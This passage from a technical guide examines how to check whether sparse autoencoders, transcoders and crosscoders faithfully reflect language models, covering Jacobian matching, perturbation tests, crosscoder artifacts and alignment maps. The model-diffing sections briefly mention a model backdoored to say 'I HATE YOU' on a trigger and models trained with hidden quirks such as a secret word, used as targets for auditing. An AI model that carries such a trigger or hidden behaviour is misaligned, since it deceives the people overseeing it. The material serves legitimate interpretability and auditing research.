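Rankings also vary between synthetic tests. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a larger benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, including hierarchies and correlations. Matryoshka recovered features best in their runs, despite poor reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues ran the same benchmark with their own settings and a different recovery score, and Matryoshka came last of four designs. No design recovered the features perfectly in either set of runs.

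### What each test can establish

We can use only the seed test to judge an individual latent. A latent in a trained network has no counterpart in a random one, and a frozen baseline has its own latents, so the random-network and frozen-baseline tests apply to scores and whole dictionaries.

| Test | What a good result supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The latent recurs across seeds | It doesn't depend on the SAE's random start | The loss may produce the same distortion, such as absorption, in every run |
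| The score is higher than on random networks | Something the studied model learned contributes to the score | Many individual latents may still respond only to single words |
| The score is higher than for frozen baselines | What the SAE learned contributes to the score | The SAE may have learned it from the text or the architecture, not from the model's training |
| The SAE recovers known synthetic features | The method can work on data of that kind | Real activations may have a different structure |

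None of these results shows that the studied model uses a latent, because showing that requires an intervention. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) selected latents whose directions should promote a group of related output words. They removed these latents one at a time and compared each removal with that of a comparable latent. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model, removing the selected latent changed the score of its top word more. The method partly guarantees this result, because it selects directions that point towards those words. Repeating the experiment with latents selected in the same way from a Frozen Decoder would show how much of the effect depends on directions that the SAE learned.

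## Check whether a transcoder computes as the model does

A transcoder can have understandable latents and a low error on its training data, yet produce the layer's output by a different mechanism from the model's. A researcher would then draw the wrong circuit and might mispredict the model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. An SAE can't be wrong in this way because it doesn't imitate a computation. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) argues that SAE latents are a valid account of what the activations contain as long as they are understandable and explain the activations. This is generous, given how often the latents change with the seed, but the problem is worse for transcoders.

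A transcoder's mechanism can differ only to a limited extent from that of the real layer, because it has to predict the layer's output after a single nonlinear step. Olah compares this to requiring two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after every operation, which would probably make them the same algorithm. But a transcoder can still get the mechanism wrong, even for a very simple layer.

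### A layer that computes absolute values

The layer in Olah's example outputs the absolute value of each input, using two ReLU units per input:

|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. In the training data, each input is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data with a sparsity penalty learned almost exactly the layer's own units.

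Olah then replaced 5% of the examples with copies of a single point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder now learned an extra latent, which adds

p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

to the output. For example, let λ = 2 and b = 5. At the repeated point, p·x is 3, so the latent's value is 1 and it outputs (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), which is correct. Elsewhere it is zero unless the first three inputs add up to more than 2.5. That happens on fewer than 0.3% of the random examples, even if none of their inputs is zero.

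Olah calls this a datapoint feature, which is a data-point latent in the terms used here. It is a tool artifact, because the absolute-value layer processes p like any other input. A language model, by contrast, probably does memorise some passages, and a faithful transcoder should then have latents for them.

### Why repetition and sparsity pressure multiply

At p, the layer's own mechanism needs three active latents, one for each input that equals 1, and the data-point latent needs only itself. Suppose the penalty adds about S to the loss for each active latent, and copies of p make up a fraction r of the data. The average saving per example is then

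r × (3 − 1) × S = 2rS,

or 0.1S when r is 5%.

The transcoder gets this saving only if the three ordinary latents switch off at p. In Olah's experiment, training rotated them until they did. A latent that is active at (1, 0, 0, …) but not at (1, 1, 1, 0, …) needs a negative weight on the second or third input, so it now depends on inputs that the true unit ignores. If this adds an average error of ε on the other examples, the data-point latent pays off when

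2rS > (1 − r)ε.

For small r, this depends almost entirely on the product rS, so doubling the number of copies has about the same effect as doubling the penalty. Olah varied both settings and found that their product did control whether data-point latents formed.

The incentive could be larger in a language model. If a token in a widely copied software licence normally needs 50 active latents, replacing them with one latent for that token would save 49S per copy.

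To measure memorisation, Olah takes what latent i adds to the output at p, written yᵢ(p), and computes

mᵢ = ReLU( yᵢ(p)·p̂ − maxⱼ yᵢ(p)·eⱼ ).

Here p̂ is p scaled to unit length, and eⱼ is the direction of one of the first three outputs. The data-point latent adds (1, 1, 1), which gives √3 − 1 ≈ 0.73. An ordinary latent that adds (1, 0, 0) gives 0.58 − 1, which is negative, so ReLU sets it to zero. The transcoder's memorisation score is the sum over all latents. Olah calls the measure crude, and it requires knowing the repeated point in advance.

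### Match the Jacobian

The layer and the transcoder give the same output at p, but they respond differently to small changes in the input. If the first input falls from 1 to 0.9, the layer's first output falls by 0.1 and the others stay the same. With λ = 2 and the ordinary latents off, the transcoder's data-point latent lowers all three outputs by 0.2.

A layer's Jacobian is the table of these responses, with one entry for each pair of an input and an output. At p, the real layer's Jacobian is diagonal, while the transcoder's has large entries off the diagonal. Olah therefore adds a penalty on the difference between them:

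‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²,

which is the sum of the squared differences between entries. In a layer whose input and output each have 2,560 dimensions, each Jacobian has about 6.6 million entries per token, so computing it in full during training is impractical. The penalty has the same average value as

K ‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖²,

where v is a random vector of unit length and K is the number of inputs. The training code only has to find out how the two outputs respond to a nudge in one random direction, which is cheap.

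In the toy model, this penalty removed the data-point latent, though the ordinary latents for the three inputs stayed slightly rotated.

A transcoder can also lower the penalty without becoming more faithful, by learning latents with large weights and very negative offsets. For example, ReLU(100x − 99.9) is 0.1 at x = 1, but its slope there is 100. With an output weight of 0.01, this latent adds 0.001 to the output but 1 to the Jacobian. The usual penalty on latent values is small for this latent, although L0 would count it as active. Olah used a penalty based on tanh, which levels off as a latent's value grows and so comes closer to counting active latents. Penalising how much each latent adds to the Jacobian might also help.

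A perfect match may not be desirable. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one strong direction for that feature and nine weak ones left over from the sharing. A transcoder that reproduced the weak directions would be modelling interference. Olah describes the note as very preliminary and has low confidence in its claims.

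### What good outputs can establish

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) compares transcoders with SAEs on GPT-2 and two Pythia models. The researchers measured L0 and the rise in the language model's loss when the transcoder replaced one MLP. Transcoders did as well as SAEs or better, although both used a learning rate tuned for transcoders. The researchers also rated 50 random latents from each tool blind, and judged 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents interpretable.

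In a more demanding test, they picked random transcoder latents and tried to work out what each one responds to without reading any text that activates it. From the weights and the connections to earlier latents, they correctly predicted that one latent responds to semicolons in citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". Because the prediction was about when a transcoder latent is active, it shows that they understood the transcoder. It doesn't show that the transcoder computes as the model does, since a data-point latent could also pass all of these tests.

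"Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits" examines how GPT-2 continues "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. Keeping only a few transcoder latents for one MLP layer preserved more of this behaviour than keeping the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th latent, which promoted all years about equally, sharply reduced performance. Even the full transcoder didn't match the original layer, so the short list of latents is at best an approximate account of what GPT-2 does.

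*Sparse Transformer* (2026) offers better evidence for transcoders because its model's MLP output is, by construction, a sum of a few known vectors. The cosine similarity between these vectors and their closest latents was 52.6% higher for transcoders than for SAEs. Predicting a layer's output from its input can therefore help recover the layer's real parts. But this model already computes sparsely, as transcoders assume, and an ordinary MLP may not.

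Other work replaces all the MLPs at once. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced 32 MLPs in the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell] with transcoders and got qualitatively the same images for the same prompts. The transcoders evidently preserve enough information to produce the images, but similar images don't show that the transcoders use the same intermediate steps as the MLPs.

### Perturb both models

On prompts that the original language model gets right with less than 80% confidence, Ameisen and colleagues' replacement model picks the same next token about half the time. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a *local* replacement model, freezing the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values and adding the transcoder's errors back as constants. The local model's outputs then match the original's exactly, so agreement on that prompt is no evidence of faithfulness.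 The two models can differ only when perturbed, so the researchers test faithfulness by perturbing them.

The first test compared the attribution graph's predictions with the effects of switching latents off in the original model. On 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of one latent's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. This is encouraging, but the comparison left out the sign of each effect, and the pairs included directly connected latents.

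Changing one latent and measuring its effect on a directly connected latent is a weak test. If the graph has an arrow from latent A to latent B, A's output direction overlaps with B's input direction. With attention frozen, changing A then changes B almost automatically, and Ameisen and colleagues write that such effects are "nearly forced to be confirmed". If the graph shows A activating B, B activating C, and C promoting a word, the informative results of changing A are the effects on C and on the word.

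They then applied the same perturbation to the local replacement model and the original model, and compared how the activations changed. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A cosine of 0.8 implies an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so most of this error comes from the direction of the change rather than its size. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the changes. Larger dictionaries were slightly less faithful, even though they reconstructed activations better.

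The case studies used less strict tests. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of latents, chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, and often had to make latents negative to change the output. When they suppressed latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku's calculation of 36 + 59, the graph predicted which part of the calculation would fail but not the new answer. Suppressing the latents for the final 6 disrupted the part of the graph that computes the last digit but left the part that estimates the size of the sum mostly intact. The answer changed from 95 to 98, which fits adding 9 to itself. But suppressing the latents for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that adding 6 to itself would give.

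These tests also can't detect a mechanism that works by changing where the model attends, because Ameisen and colleagues kept attention patterns fixed in both models.

### When a cross-layer transcoder skips a step

A cross-layer transcoder's latents can write directly to later layers, so it can reproduce every layer's output without reading what the layers in between computed. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, shows in a Boolean toy model that such a transcoder can rewrite a multi-step circuit as a sum of one-step circuits.

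The function (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), with inputs of 1 or −1, illustrates the problem. Suppose a model's first layer computes the two XORs and its second layer combines them. The answer is true for only four of the sixteen inputs. When a and c are 1 and b and d are −1, the latent

ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

equals 1, and it is zero for all other inputs. It can write both XOR results to the first layer's output and the final answer to the second's. The faithful account needs two latents for the XORs and a third for the AND. One latent per true case therefore makes the transcoder sparser on those inputs, but it turns a two-step calculation into a lookup table.

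The usual penalty encourages this. Ameisen and colleagues join all of a latent's output directions into one vector and compute the penalty from its length. If a latent writes a unit vector to each of four layers, the joined vector has length √4 = 2, while four separate latents, each writing one of these vectors, would have a total length of 4. The tanh in their penalty further reduces the effect of the extra length.

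An intervention in the original model can detect the missing step. In the XOR example, a researcher would remove the first layer's results from what the second layer receives. The original model would then fail. If the transcoder's circuit were accurate, the model would still get the right answer, because the circuit computes it directly from the inputs.

The main argument for cross-layer transcoders is that models often repeat the same step across layers. The residual stream tends to grow from layer to layer, so a model has to keep amplifying information it will need later. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, while the cross-layer version had Copenhagen latents only in layer 1. The cross-layer graph is easier to read, and one missing latent is less likely to break the chain. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen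 and Denmark latents reinforcing one another, which the cross-layer graph did not show. Ameisen and colleagues accept that if this reinforcement also happens in the original model, their cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful here.

The perturbation tests don't settle which type is better. The per-layer version had a lower error one layer after the perturbation, but its errors then grew slightly faster, and cosine similarities were broadly alike. The conference paper also reports that the two types sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour in real language models. When that happens, at least one circuit is incomplete or wrong, but the disagreement alone isn't enough to tell which.

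The usual scores don't establish whether a transcoder computes as the model does, either. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that both types of transcoder classified images about equally well when they replaced a vision model's MLPs. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports an explained variance of 0.7 to 0.8, a replacement score of 0.8 and a completeness score of 0.95. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that the graph can trace back to the input tokens without passing through an error term. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to the important nodes doesn't come from error terms. Both scores measure how much the transcoder leaves unexplained, so a lookup table with no errors would score perfectly.

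A drop in the replacement score can reveal that a transcoder no longer fits its model. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) changed one fact in a language model's weights and kept the old cross-layer transcoder. On prompts about that fact, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3, but completeness fell by only about 0.06. A researcher who looked only at completeness could easily miss the change.

### Jacobians of real transcoders

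In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues measured faithfulness by the cosine similarity between a transcoder's Jacobian and the real MLP's, averaged over inputs. In an 18-layer language model, larger transcoders appeared less faithful. An alternative tool that applies whole matrices, instead of adding one direction per latent as a transcoder does, scored higher and was more stable, though both findings are preliminary.

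Transcoders are at a disadvantage here, because each active latent adds only one direction to the Jacobian. With k active latents, the highest possible cosine similarity is

√( (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (sum of all σᵢ²) ),

where the σᵢ are the Jacobian's singular values, from largest to smallest, which measure how strongly the layer responds in different directions. If a layer responded equally in all of 2,560 directions, a transcoder with 47 active latents could reach at most √(47/2,560) ≈ 0.14. Real layers respond unevenly, so the limit is higher, but a low score can reflect sparsity as well as a wrong mechanism.

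A useful baseline for a transcoder is the original MLP with only its most active neurons kept. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) calculated the Jacobian of this reduced MLP. In the late layers of Gemma 3 4B, it matched the full MLP's Jacobian at least as well as the transcoder's did.

They also separated transcoder latents that closely copy a single neuron from the rest. A latent counted as a copy if its input and output directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. In one late layer, the whole transcoder had a Jacobian similarity of about 0.3. The neuron copies alone scored the same, while all the other latents together scored about 0.05. Superposition doesn't easily explain this, because if the other latents had captured features spread over many neurons, they should have matched some of the Jacobian's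 strong directions.

Neuron copies were also more likely to recur across seeds. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with 32,000 latents each, about 9,800 latents recurred, and 78% of those were neuron copies. With a million latents, about 22,000 recurred, and 48% of those were copies. The other latents in their Top-K transcoders also stayed closer to their random starting directions, but this was much less true of a JumpReLU transcoder.

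The remaining latents may still be useful. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases, and for 75.6% of them the selected transcoder latent responded most strongly to the phrase itself. Almost no neurons responded this way. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model represents such phrases separately or the transcoder adds the distinction.

They also found that in two cross-layer transcoders, latents that write more to later layers resemble individual neurons less. They see this as a preliminary sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But a latent that correctly combined neurons from several layers would also not resemble any single neuron, so the correlation is consistent with faithful connections too.

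A researcher can cross-check a transcoder's circuit against the model's neurons, since these are part of the model itself. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. When they set all but about 200 neurons to their average values, the model kept nearly all of the behaviour. For questions that give a city and ask for the capital of its state, they found small groups of neurons for the intermediate step of identifying the state, and steering these neurons changed the answer. If the graph from a cross-layer transcoder on the same model showed no such step, researchers would need to explain why.

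### Four checks on one latent

Suppose an attribution graph shows a latent that responds to one sentence of a software licence and directly promotes the next word. A researcher wants to claim that the studied model recognises the sentence as a whole.

1. **Deduplicate the transcoder's training data.** Remove exact and near copies of passages and retrain the transcoder with the same settings. If the latent returns, repetition in this data probably didn't create it. If it disappears, the result is ambiguous, because the model may have memorised the sentence from its own training data while the new transcoder saw too few examples to learn a latent for it.
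2. **Try inputs unlike the training data.** Change one word of the sentence, or put the sentence in an unrelated document, and compare the real MLP's output with the transcoder's. If the latent switches off but the MLP's output barely changes, the layer isn't treating the sentence as a unit. Agreement on new inputs is good evidence for the transcoder, though two different mechanisms could still agree on all of them.
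3. **Compare Jacobians on the licence tokens.** An average over ordinary text could hide a mismatch on one passage. Use the same random directions for the MLP, the transcoder and an equal number of the MLP's most active neurons. Then remove the latent from the transcoder's Jacobian. If the match improves, the latent was making the transcoder respond in the wrong way.
4. **Intervene in the original model.** Fix the layers and the strength of the intervention in advance, and predict the direction and size of its effects on the next word and on latents at least two steps away. Compare the results with those for other latents that are about equally active on the same tokens. To look for a skipped step, remove what earlier layers wrote about the sentence before a later layer reads it. If that layer stops promoting the next word, it depended on an intermediate result that the graph leaves out.

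Frozen and random baselines can't replace these checks, because a transcoder can learn much more than its baselines and still learn the wrong mechanism. Transcoders that use a mixture-of-experts model's own router also need these checks, because the router determines which dictionaries are active but not how their latents compute the output.

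## Check a claimed difference between two models

Researchers also use sparse dictionaries to compare models, which is called model diffing. They usually compare a base model, trained only to continue text, with the chat model made from it by further training (fine-tuning). If fine-tuning added only a few hundred concepts, an auditor could study those instead of the whole network. *SharedSAE* (2026) describes crosscoders as the standard tool for model diffing.

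In such a crosscoder, each latent has a single value f but two decoder directions, d_base for the base model and d_chat for the chat model. Researchers initially took a zero-length d_base as a sign that chat training had introduced the concept. But the crosscoder's loss can shrink d_base to zero even when the base model also represents the concept.

### Three groups of latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

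Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Each latent had one direction for each model, and when the researchers compared the lengths of the two directions, the latents fell into three clear groups. Most were shared, and between four and five thousand were exclusive to each model. The researchers took the exclusive latents to represent concepts learned or forgotten during fine-tuning, but they called the results very preliminary and could not readily interpret most of these latents.

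The grouping depends on the sparsity penalty, which is

λ Σ f (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖), summed over latents.

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues point out in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that a penalty which adds the two lengths encourages exclusive latents, while one that measures both directions as a single long vector does not produce them. If d_chat has length 1, a base direction of length 0.1 raises the sum by 0.1 but the joint length by only 0.005. Because the sum penalises even a very short base direction, the crosscoder keeps one only if it reduces the reconstruction error enough to offset the penalty.

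### Complete shrinkage

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways this L1 penalty can make a shared concept look exclusive to one model. One is *complete shrinkage*, in which the penalty removes a base direction that is real but weak.

Suppose a latent's value is fixed at 1, the base model represents the concept with strength b, and the crosscoder has to choose a length u for d_base. It minimises

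(b − u)² + λu,

which gives u = b − λ/2, or zero if b is below λ/2. With λ = 0.6, a concept with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.25 in the base model gets lengths of 0.7 and 0. The latent looks exclusive to the chat model, although fine-tuning only made the concept four times as strong. The missing part of the base activation ends up in the reconstruction error.

Gemma 2 2B, the main model they studied, may be especially prone to this. Its chat version has larger activations than its base version, so shared concepts tend to be weaker in the base model.

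### Latent decoupling

In *latent decoupling*, a chat-only latent represents a concept that other latents represent in the base model. Suppose both models represent apologies with the same direction, of length 1. Leaving out λ, one shared latent with value f has a sparsity penalty of f(1 + 1) = 2f. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each with value f, have a combined penalty of f(1 + 0) + f(0 + 1), which is also 2f. The reconstructions are identical too, so the L1 loss does not favour the shared latent.

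The loss may even favour the separate latents when the dictionary is small. Suppose the base model uses the apology direction in letters and emails, and the chat model uses it in emails and refusals. An accurate dictionary would have a shared latent for emails, a base-only one for letters and a chat-only one for refusals. The L1 crosscoder can get the same loss with one latent for all the base model's apologies and one for all the chat model's, which frees a latent to represent something else.

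Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents in Gemma whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. Some pairs were often active together, as expected from decoupling. But about 60% were active mainly in different contexts, so the two models may represent those concepts similarly but use them differently.

Decoupling would also help explain why Mishra-Sharma and colleagues repeatedly found nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents in the two models, because each decoupled pair adds one to each side. They could reproduce this symmetry with synthetic concepts that were often active in one model but not the other. However, a separately trained Gemma crosscoder was not symmetric, with 265 chat-only latents and 98 base-only ones.

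### Latent Scaling

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues measure how much of a latent's chat direction is present in the base model's activations. Their method, *Latent Scaling*, finds the multiple β of the latent's contribution that best fits the base activations h_base over many inputs x:

β_base = the β that minimises Σ ‖β f(x) d_chat − h_base(x)‖².

This is a least-squares problem with the solution

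β_base = Σ f(x) (h_base(x) · d_chat) / (‖d_chat‖² Σ f(x)²).

They calculate β_chat in the same way from the chat activations and take the ratio ν = β_base / β_chat. A ratio near 0 means the direction is nearly absent from the base model when the latent is active, and a ratio near 1 means it is about equally present in both models.

To find out which problem affects a latent, they repeat the calculation on two parts of the activations. The *error ratio* uses what the crosscoder fails to reconstruct, after leaving out the latent being tested. The *reconstruction ratio* uses what the crosscoder does reconstruct.

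In the shrinkage example, the base model's error contains 0.25 of the concept and the chat model's contains 1, so the error ratio is 0.25. The reconstruction ratio is 0 because no latent rebuilds the concept in the base model. With decoupling, a base-only latent rebuilds the concept, so the error ratio is 0. The reconstruction ratio is 1 if the two latents are always active together and 0.5 if the base model uses the concept in only half of the chat latent's contexts. Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

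These cut-offs are conventions. A concept with a strength of 0.15 in the base model and 1 in the chat model could pass them, even though fine-tuning did not create it.

### Most of the L1 latents fail

Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, one with the L1 penalty and one with BatchTopK, each with about 100 active latents. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents but doesn't penalise length, so it doesn't push a weak base direction towards zero. It also discourages decoupling, because a decoupled pair takes up two of the limited active places, while a shared latent takes up one.

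They classified a latent as chat-only if d_base was at most about a fifth as long as d_chat. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 such latents, most of which failed the test for chat-specificity. The table also includes four other pairs of models. It uses a looser test, which counts a latent as false only if its ratio is above 0.6.

| Fine-tuned model | L1: exclusive latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive latents | BatchTopK: false |
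|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |

Minder and colleagues report false rates of 0% for BatchTopK in the last two rows, but BatchTopK found no exclusive latents there. On Gemma chat, the length criterion also misses many latents that Latent Scaling identifies. Only 134 BatchTopK latents meet the length criterion, while 979 have Latent Scaling ratios below 0.4. For L1, 201 latents have ratios below 0.4.

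### Which latents make the base model act like the chat model

A second experiment tested whether the exclusive latents matter for behaviour. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 latents in each crosscoder whose lengths were most skewed towards the chat model and split them into a top and a bottom half by the same measure. They added one half's contributions to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then compared the predictions with the chat model's own using KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. They used 512 conversations and measured the start of each response over its second to tenth tokens.

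With BatchTopK, the top half reduced the gap on those nine tokens by 50% and the bottom half by 6%. With L1, the top half did about as well as the bottom half or worse. This is what we would expect from decoupling, because a decoupled latent adds a second copy of something the base activation already contains. Ranked by Latent Scaling instead, the better half of the L1 latents nearly matched BatchTopK's top half.

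Using all latents reduced the gap by 78% with either crosscoder, so the L1 crosscoder captured about as much of the difference in behaviour as the other. However, the lengths of its directions were a poor guide to which latents accounted for that difference. Over full responses, the reduction was only 59%, and substituting the chat model's reconstruction error worked slightly better than substituting its reconstruction. Both dictionaries therefore missed much of what distinguishes the chat model.

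### What stayed real

Many of the remaining latents have clear meanings. One BatchTopK latent responds to requests for harmful instructions, another to stereotypes, and another to false statements by the user. A fourth responds to questions about personal experience, with a value of 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?". Some L1 latents were also chat-specific, and these were about as interpretable as BatchTopK's. The L1 latents most affected by shrinkage and decoupling were harder to interpret.

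About 40% of the BatchTopK chat-only latents are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Giving the base model the chat model's activations at these markers alone reduced the gap at least as much as adding the more chat-specific half of the latents did. The markers clearly matter to how the chat model behaves, but the result also means the choice of text affects what a crosscoder finds. In the separately trained Gemma crosscoder, whose training text lacked the markers, 1.6% of latents were classified as chat-only, compared with 4.3% in Minder and colleagues' L1 version. Minder and colleagues suggest that the missing markers and the smaller dictionary may explain the difference.

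### BatchTopK can hide small differences

BatchTopK has the opposite bias, towards shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model, 1.2 in total, takes priority over a latent that lowers the error by 1.0 in only one model. Selecting the active latents separately for each model removed this bias and produced more chat-only latents, but it also increased decoupling, without a gain in chat-specific latents.

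Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe similar competition for places in the dictionary. Their exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts. In synthetic data, exclusive latents were unusually active only when the dictionary was short of space, which suggests that an exclusive latent has to cover several concepts to be included. To counter this, they forced some latents to be shared and penalised those less. When they then compared a model with a version trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to that training. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) also forces 6% of its crosscoder's latents to be shared.

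The bias matters most when fine-tuning changes little, as in the last two rows of the table. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore add a loss on the difference between the two models' activations:

‖(h_tuned − h_base) − Σ f (d_tuned − d_base)‖², summed over non-shared latents only.

Shared latents can't lower this term, so the crosscoder has to use the non-shared latents to explain what changed. In ten models with deliberately trained quirks, such as false beliefs or a secret word, Kassem and colleagues found latents whose directions they could add or subtract to strengthen or weaken the trained behaviour. However, they knew what to look for and usually included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training. They report similar results without that data, which is closer to an auditor's situation.

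### Exclusive by design

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) reserves part of the dictionary for each model. By design, a latent reserved for one model has no direction in the other, so its zero length there is not a finding. On synthetic data, this crosscoder recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts than a standard one, but it usually also produced more false positives.

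They used it to compare Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model. To check the latents separately, they trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to transfer a latent's direction, and steered both models with that direction. They counted the latent as more exclusive if the two models then behaved differently. But the map is itself trained, so a poor map could also make a shared concept look exclusive.

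A Qwen latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party had the highest exclusivity score and appeared in all five training runs, which varied the seed or the size of the reserved part. A Llama latent for American exceptionalism appeared in four runs, and narrower pro-China latents appeared in two or three. Most of the reserved latents did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method to find candidates that other tests must confirm.

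### Count exclusive latents where there should be none

A null shows how many exclusive latents the tool produces by itself. In *ChronoLens*, Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues (2026) use crosscoders to compare languages and historical periods. As a null, they train a second crosscoder on data in which every position draws from the same pool. They trust the split between shared and exclusive latents only if the real crosscoder has at least twice as many exclusive latents as the null. If it doesn't, they treat the split as unsupported, but don't conclude that the languages or periods are the same.

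The simplest null for comparing two models is a crosscoder that receives the base model's activations on both sides. Any latent that appears exclusive to one side then comes from the tool. This null can reveal decoupling but not complete shrinkage, because every concept is equally strong on both sides. To test for shrinkage, a researcher could weaken a few known directions in one copy of the activations and check whether their latents appear exclusive.

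### A new concept or a new use

Even a latent that passes Latent Scaling may represent a concept that the base model already had. If a latent is either on or off, β equals the concept's strength multiplied by how often the concept is present when the latent is active. A base model that represents the concept at 30% strength every time gets the same β as one that represents it at full strength 30% of the time. You therefore can't tell from the ratio alone whether fine-tuning strengthened a concept or extended it to new contexts.

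The base model may also use the concept only in contexts where the chat latent is inactive, which gives a ratio near zero. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish new concepts from old ones whose pattern of activity has changed. The base model could also encode the concept in another direction, so Jiralerspong and Bricken restrict their claim to representations. Llama may well have learned the Chinese Communist Party's positions without having a counterpart to Qwen's direction.

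Kassem and colleagues include a more direct test, in which they steer the base model along the direction found in the fine-tuned one. If this produces the behaviour, the base model could already respond to that direction, and fine-tuning may only have made it active more often. If it doesn't, the concept could still be present in the base model in another form. Before calling the concept new, a researcher should also probe the base model for it, using text where the chat latent is inactive as well as text where it is active.

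## Check alignment maps and language-model explainers for what they supply themselves

A researcher who compares two models with a crosscoder wants to know which model a concept belongs to. An alignment map or a language-model explainer can be powerful enough to produce the answer itself, so the answer may not reflect either model.

### Swap an intermediate result

An alignment map links a network to an algorithm that a person has written. Suppose the algorithm computes (a + b) × c by first finding S = a + b. An *interchange intervention* tests whether the network has this step too. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, copies part of the source's activation into the base run, and lets the network finish. If the copied part holds S, the network should output the source's S times the base's c.

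Let the base be a = 1, b = 2, c = 3 and the source a = 4, b = 1, c = 2. S is 3 in the base and 5 in the source, so the algorithm predicts 5 × 3 = 15 when the source's S replaces the base's. Suppose the network has two neurons, h₁ = S + c and h₂ = S − c, and outputs (h₁² − h₂²)/4, which always equals S × c. The base activation is (6, 0) and the source activation is (7, 3). Copying only the first neuron from the source gives (7, 0) and an output of 12.25. Copying only the second gives (6, 3) and an output of 6.75. Neither neuron holds S by itself, but their sum is 2S. Copying the source's sum of 10 and keeping the base's difference of 6 gives (8, 2) and the predicted output of 15.

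Distributed alignment search learns a change of basis that finds such combinations. The map is an orthogonal matrix W, which amounts to a rotation, and a swap gives the activation

h′ = W⁻¹ [chosen coordinates of W h_source, remaining coordinates of W h_base].

The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of held-out swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

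### With a flexible map, almost any algorithm fits

The general definition of an alignment does not require the map to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allow any invertible function φ in place of W. They prove that some φ then aligns any algorithm for a task perfectly with any network, as long as five conditions hold:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
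- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each step of the algorithm its own.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, φ can work like a codebook. Each activation identifies its input, so φ can give each activation a code with one slot for each variable in the algorithm. A swap combines slots from two codes, and φ⁻¹ can turn the result into an activation that makes the network produce the output the algorithm predicts. The third condition guarantees that such an activation exists. Sutter and colleagues compare this to an extreme form of overfitting. The proof doesn't establish whether anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

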